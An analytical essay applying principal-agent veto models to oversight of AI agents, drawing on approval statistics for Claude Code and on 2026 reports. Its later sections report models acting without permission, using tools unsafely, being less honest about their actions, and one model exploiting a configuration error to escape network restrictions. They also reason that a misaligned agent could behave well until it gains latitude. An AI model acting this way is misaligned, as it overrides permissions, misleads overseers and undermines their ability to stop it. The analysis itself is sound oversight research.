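If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, she would stop it every time it asked, whatever her own estimate of the danger. Asking would then be worthwhile as long as the robot thought there was at least a 12 per cent chance (100/840) that she is an operator who minds the damage. Without that understanding, she intervenes only if she already thinks the chance of danger is above 34 per cent. Tong attributes the extra harm in this second case to communication that isn't credible.

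A request is informative only if the robot rarely makes one when a proposal is safe. To extend Tong's example, suppose that 1 per cent of proposals are dangerous and the robot always asks about those. A request then raises the operator's estimate of danger above 34 per cent only if the robot asks about fewer than 2 per cent of the safe proposals. If it asks about every proposal, her estimate stays at 1 per cent and she should approve.

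Over time the operator can learn from accidents. The robot can also start asking before she responds to requests, so that she takes later ones seriously. Tong finds that the robot must be slightly more confident that she minds the damage for this to beat never asking, because the first request is wasted. With a discount factor of 0.9, the required probability that she minds rises from 12 to 13 per cent.

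### How people use their veto

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can approve each action separately or let the agent run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything in advance in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

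This is roughly what the expertise model predicts if experience gives users better evidence that the agent does what they want. But other explanations are possible. The default setting required approval, so some users may only have been changing it to suit their taste. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The data come from one company's product and mostly cover software work, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find.

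Many people who keep the veto seem to hardly use it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a study of 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones, only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

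Anthropic published these figures to support a change that replaced most requests with automatic checks. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because they weren't working on their own projects. We can still put the figures into the off-switch game. Suppose that 1 per cent of commands are dangerous and that people wrongly refuse 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Share of dangerous commands people catch | How many times the benefit of a harmless command a dangerous one must cost before asking pays |
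|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 13.6% | 15 |
| 5% | 40 |

Asking for approval may still be right for commands that could destroy a company's data, but it is hard to justify for routine ones. Based on Tong's model, asking less often might also make people read the remaining requests more carefully. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Plans may get more attention because they come up less often, but they also contain more to disagree with.

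In the veto model, a proposer who learns that the other side nearly always accepts has a reason to demand more. An AI with aims of its own would have the same reason if it learned that people approve nearly all its actions. This is an inference from the model, and Anthropic's figures don't show any system acting on such a reason.

### Limits that change and limits that fail

OpenAI has restricted several of its systems in 2026. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for long tasks that took unwanted actions the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused employees' access, added monitoring and new tests, and then restored limited access.

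In September OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. In terms of the Oversight Game, it acted when it should have asked. The model was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, so exceeding its authority wasn't the only reason for the decision.

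GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI gave it less latitude. This fits the expertise model, in which the more biased an agent is, the less its knowledge is worth to the principal. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November.

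These cases fit poorly with the assumption that the principal commits to a menu. OpenAI tightened and loosened its limits as it learned more. Users change their limits too. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of them had at some point bypassed permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. If an agent's freedom depends on its past conduct, a badly aligned agent has a reason to behave well until it has more freedom. A model with a single decision leaves this out. An agent can also make another proposal after one is refused, as in the models of repeated offers.

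The delegation models also assume that a veto always works. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September to bypass its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central control that can halt a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, but an agent that takes two actions a second could complete 70 in that time.

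Finally, a veto may not restore the status quo. Refusing an action before it starts leaves things as they were, but experienced users of Claude Code often rely on interrupting the agent instead. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave records in two places, which can be worse than finishing the move or never starting it.

A veto holder accepts more when refusing leaves her worse off. If stopping the agent would lead to −0.2 instead of 0, a veto holder with an ideal of 0.45 would accept outcomes up to 1.1 instead of 0.9, so the agent could get its ideal of 1. An agent that acts before asking can therefore get approval for something she would have refused at the start.

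Withholding a model from the public doesn't restore the earlier situation either, because the developer still has the model and may use it internally. Exame reports that Anthropic said keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate its risks.
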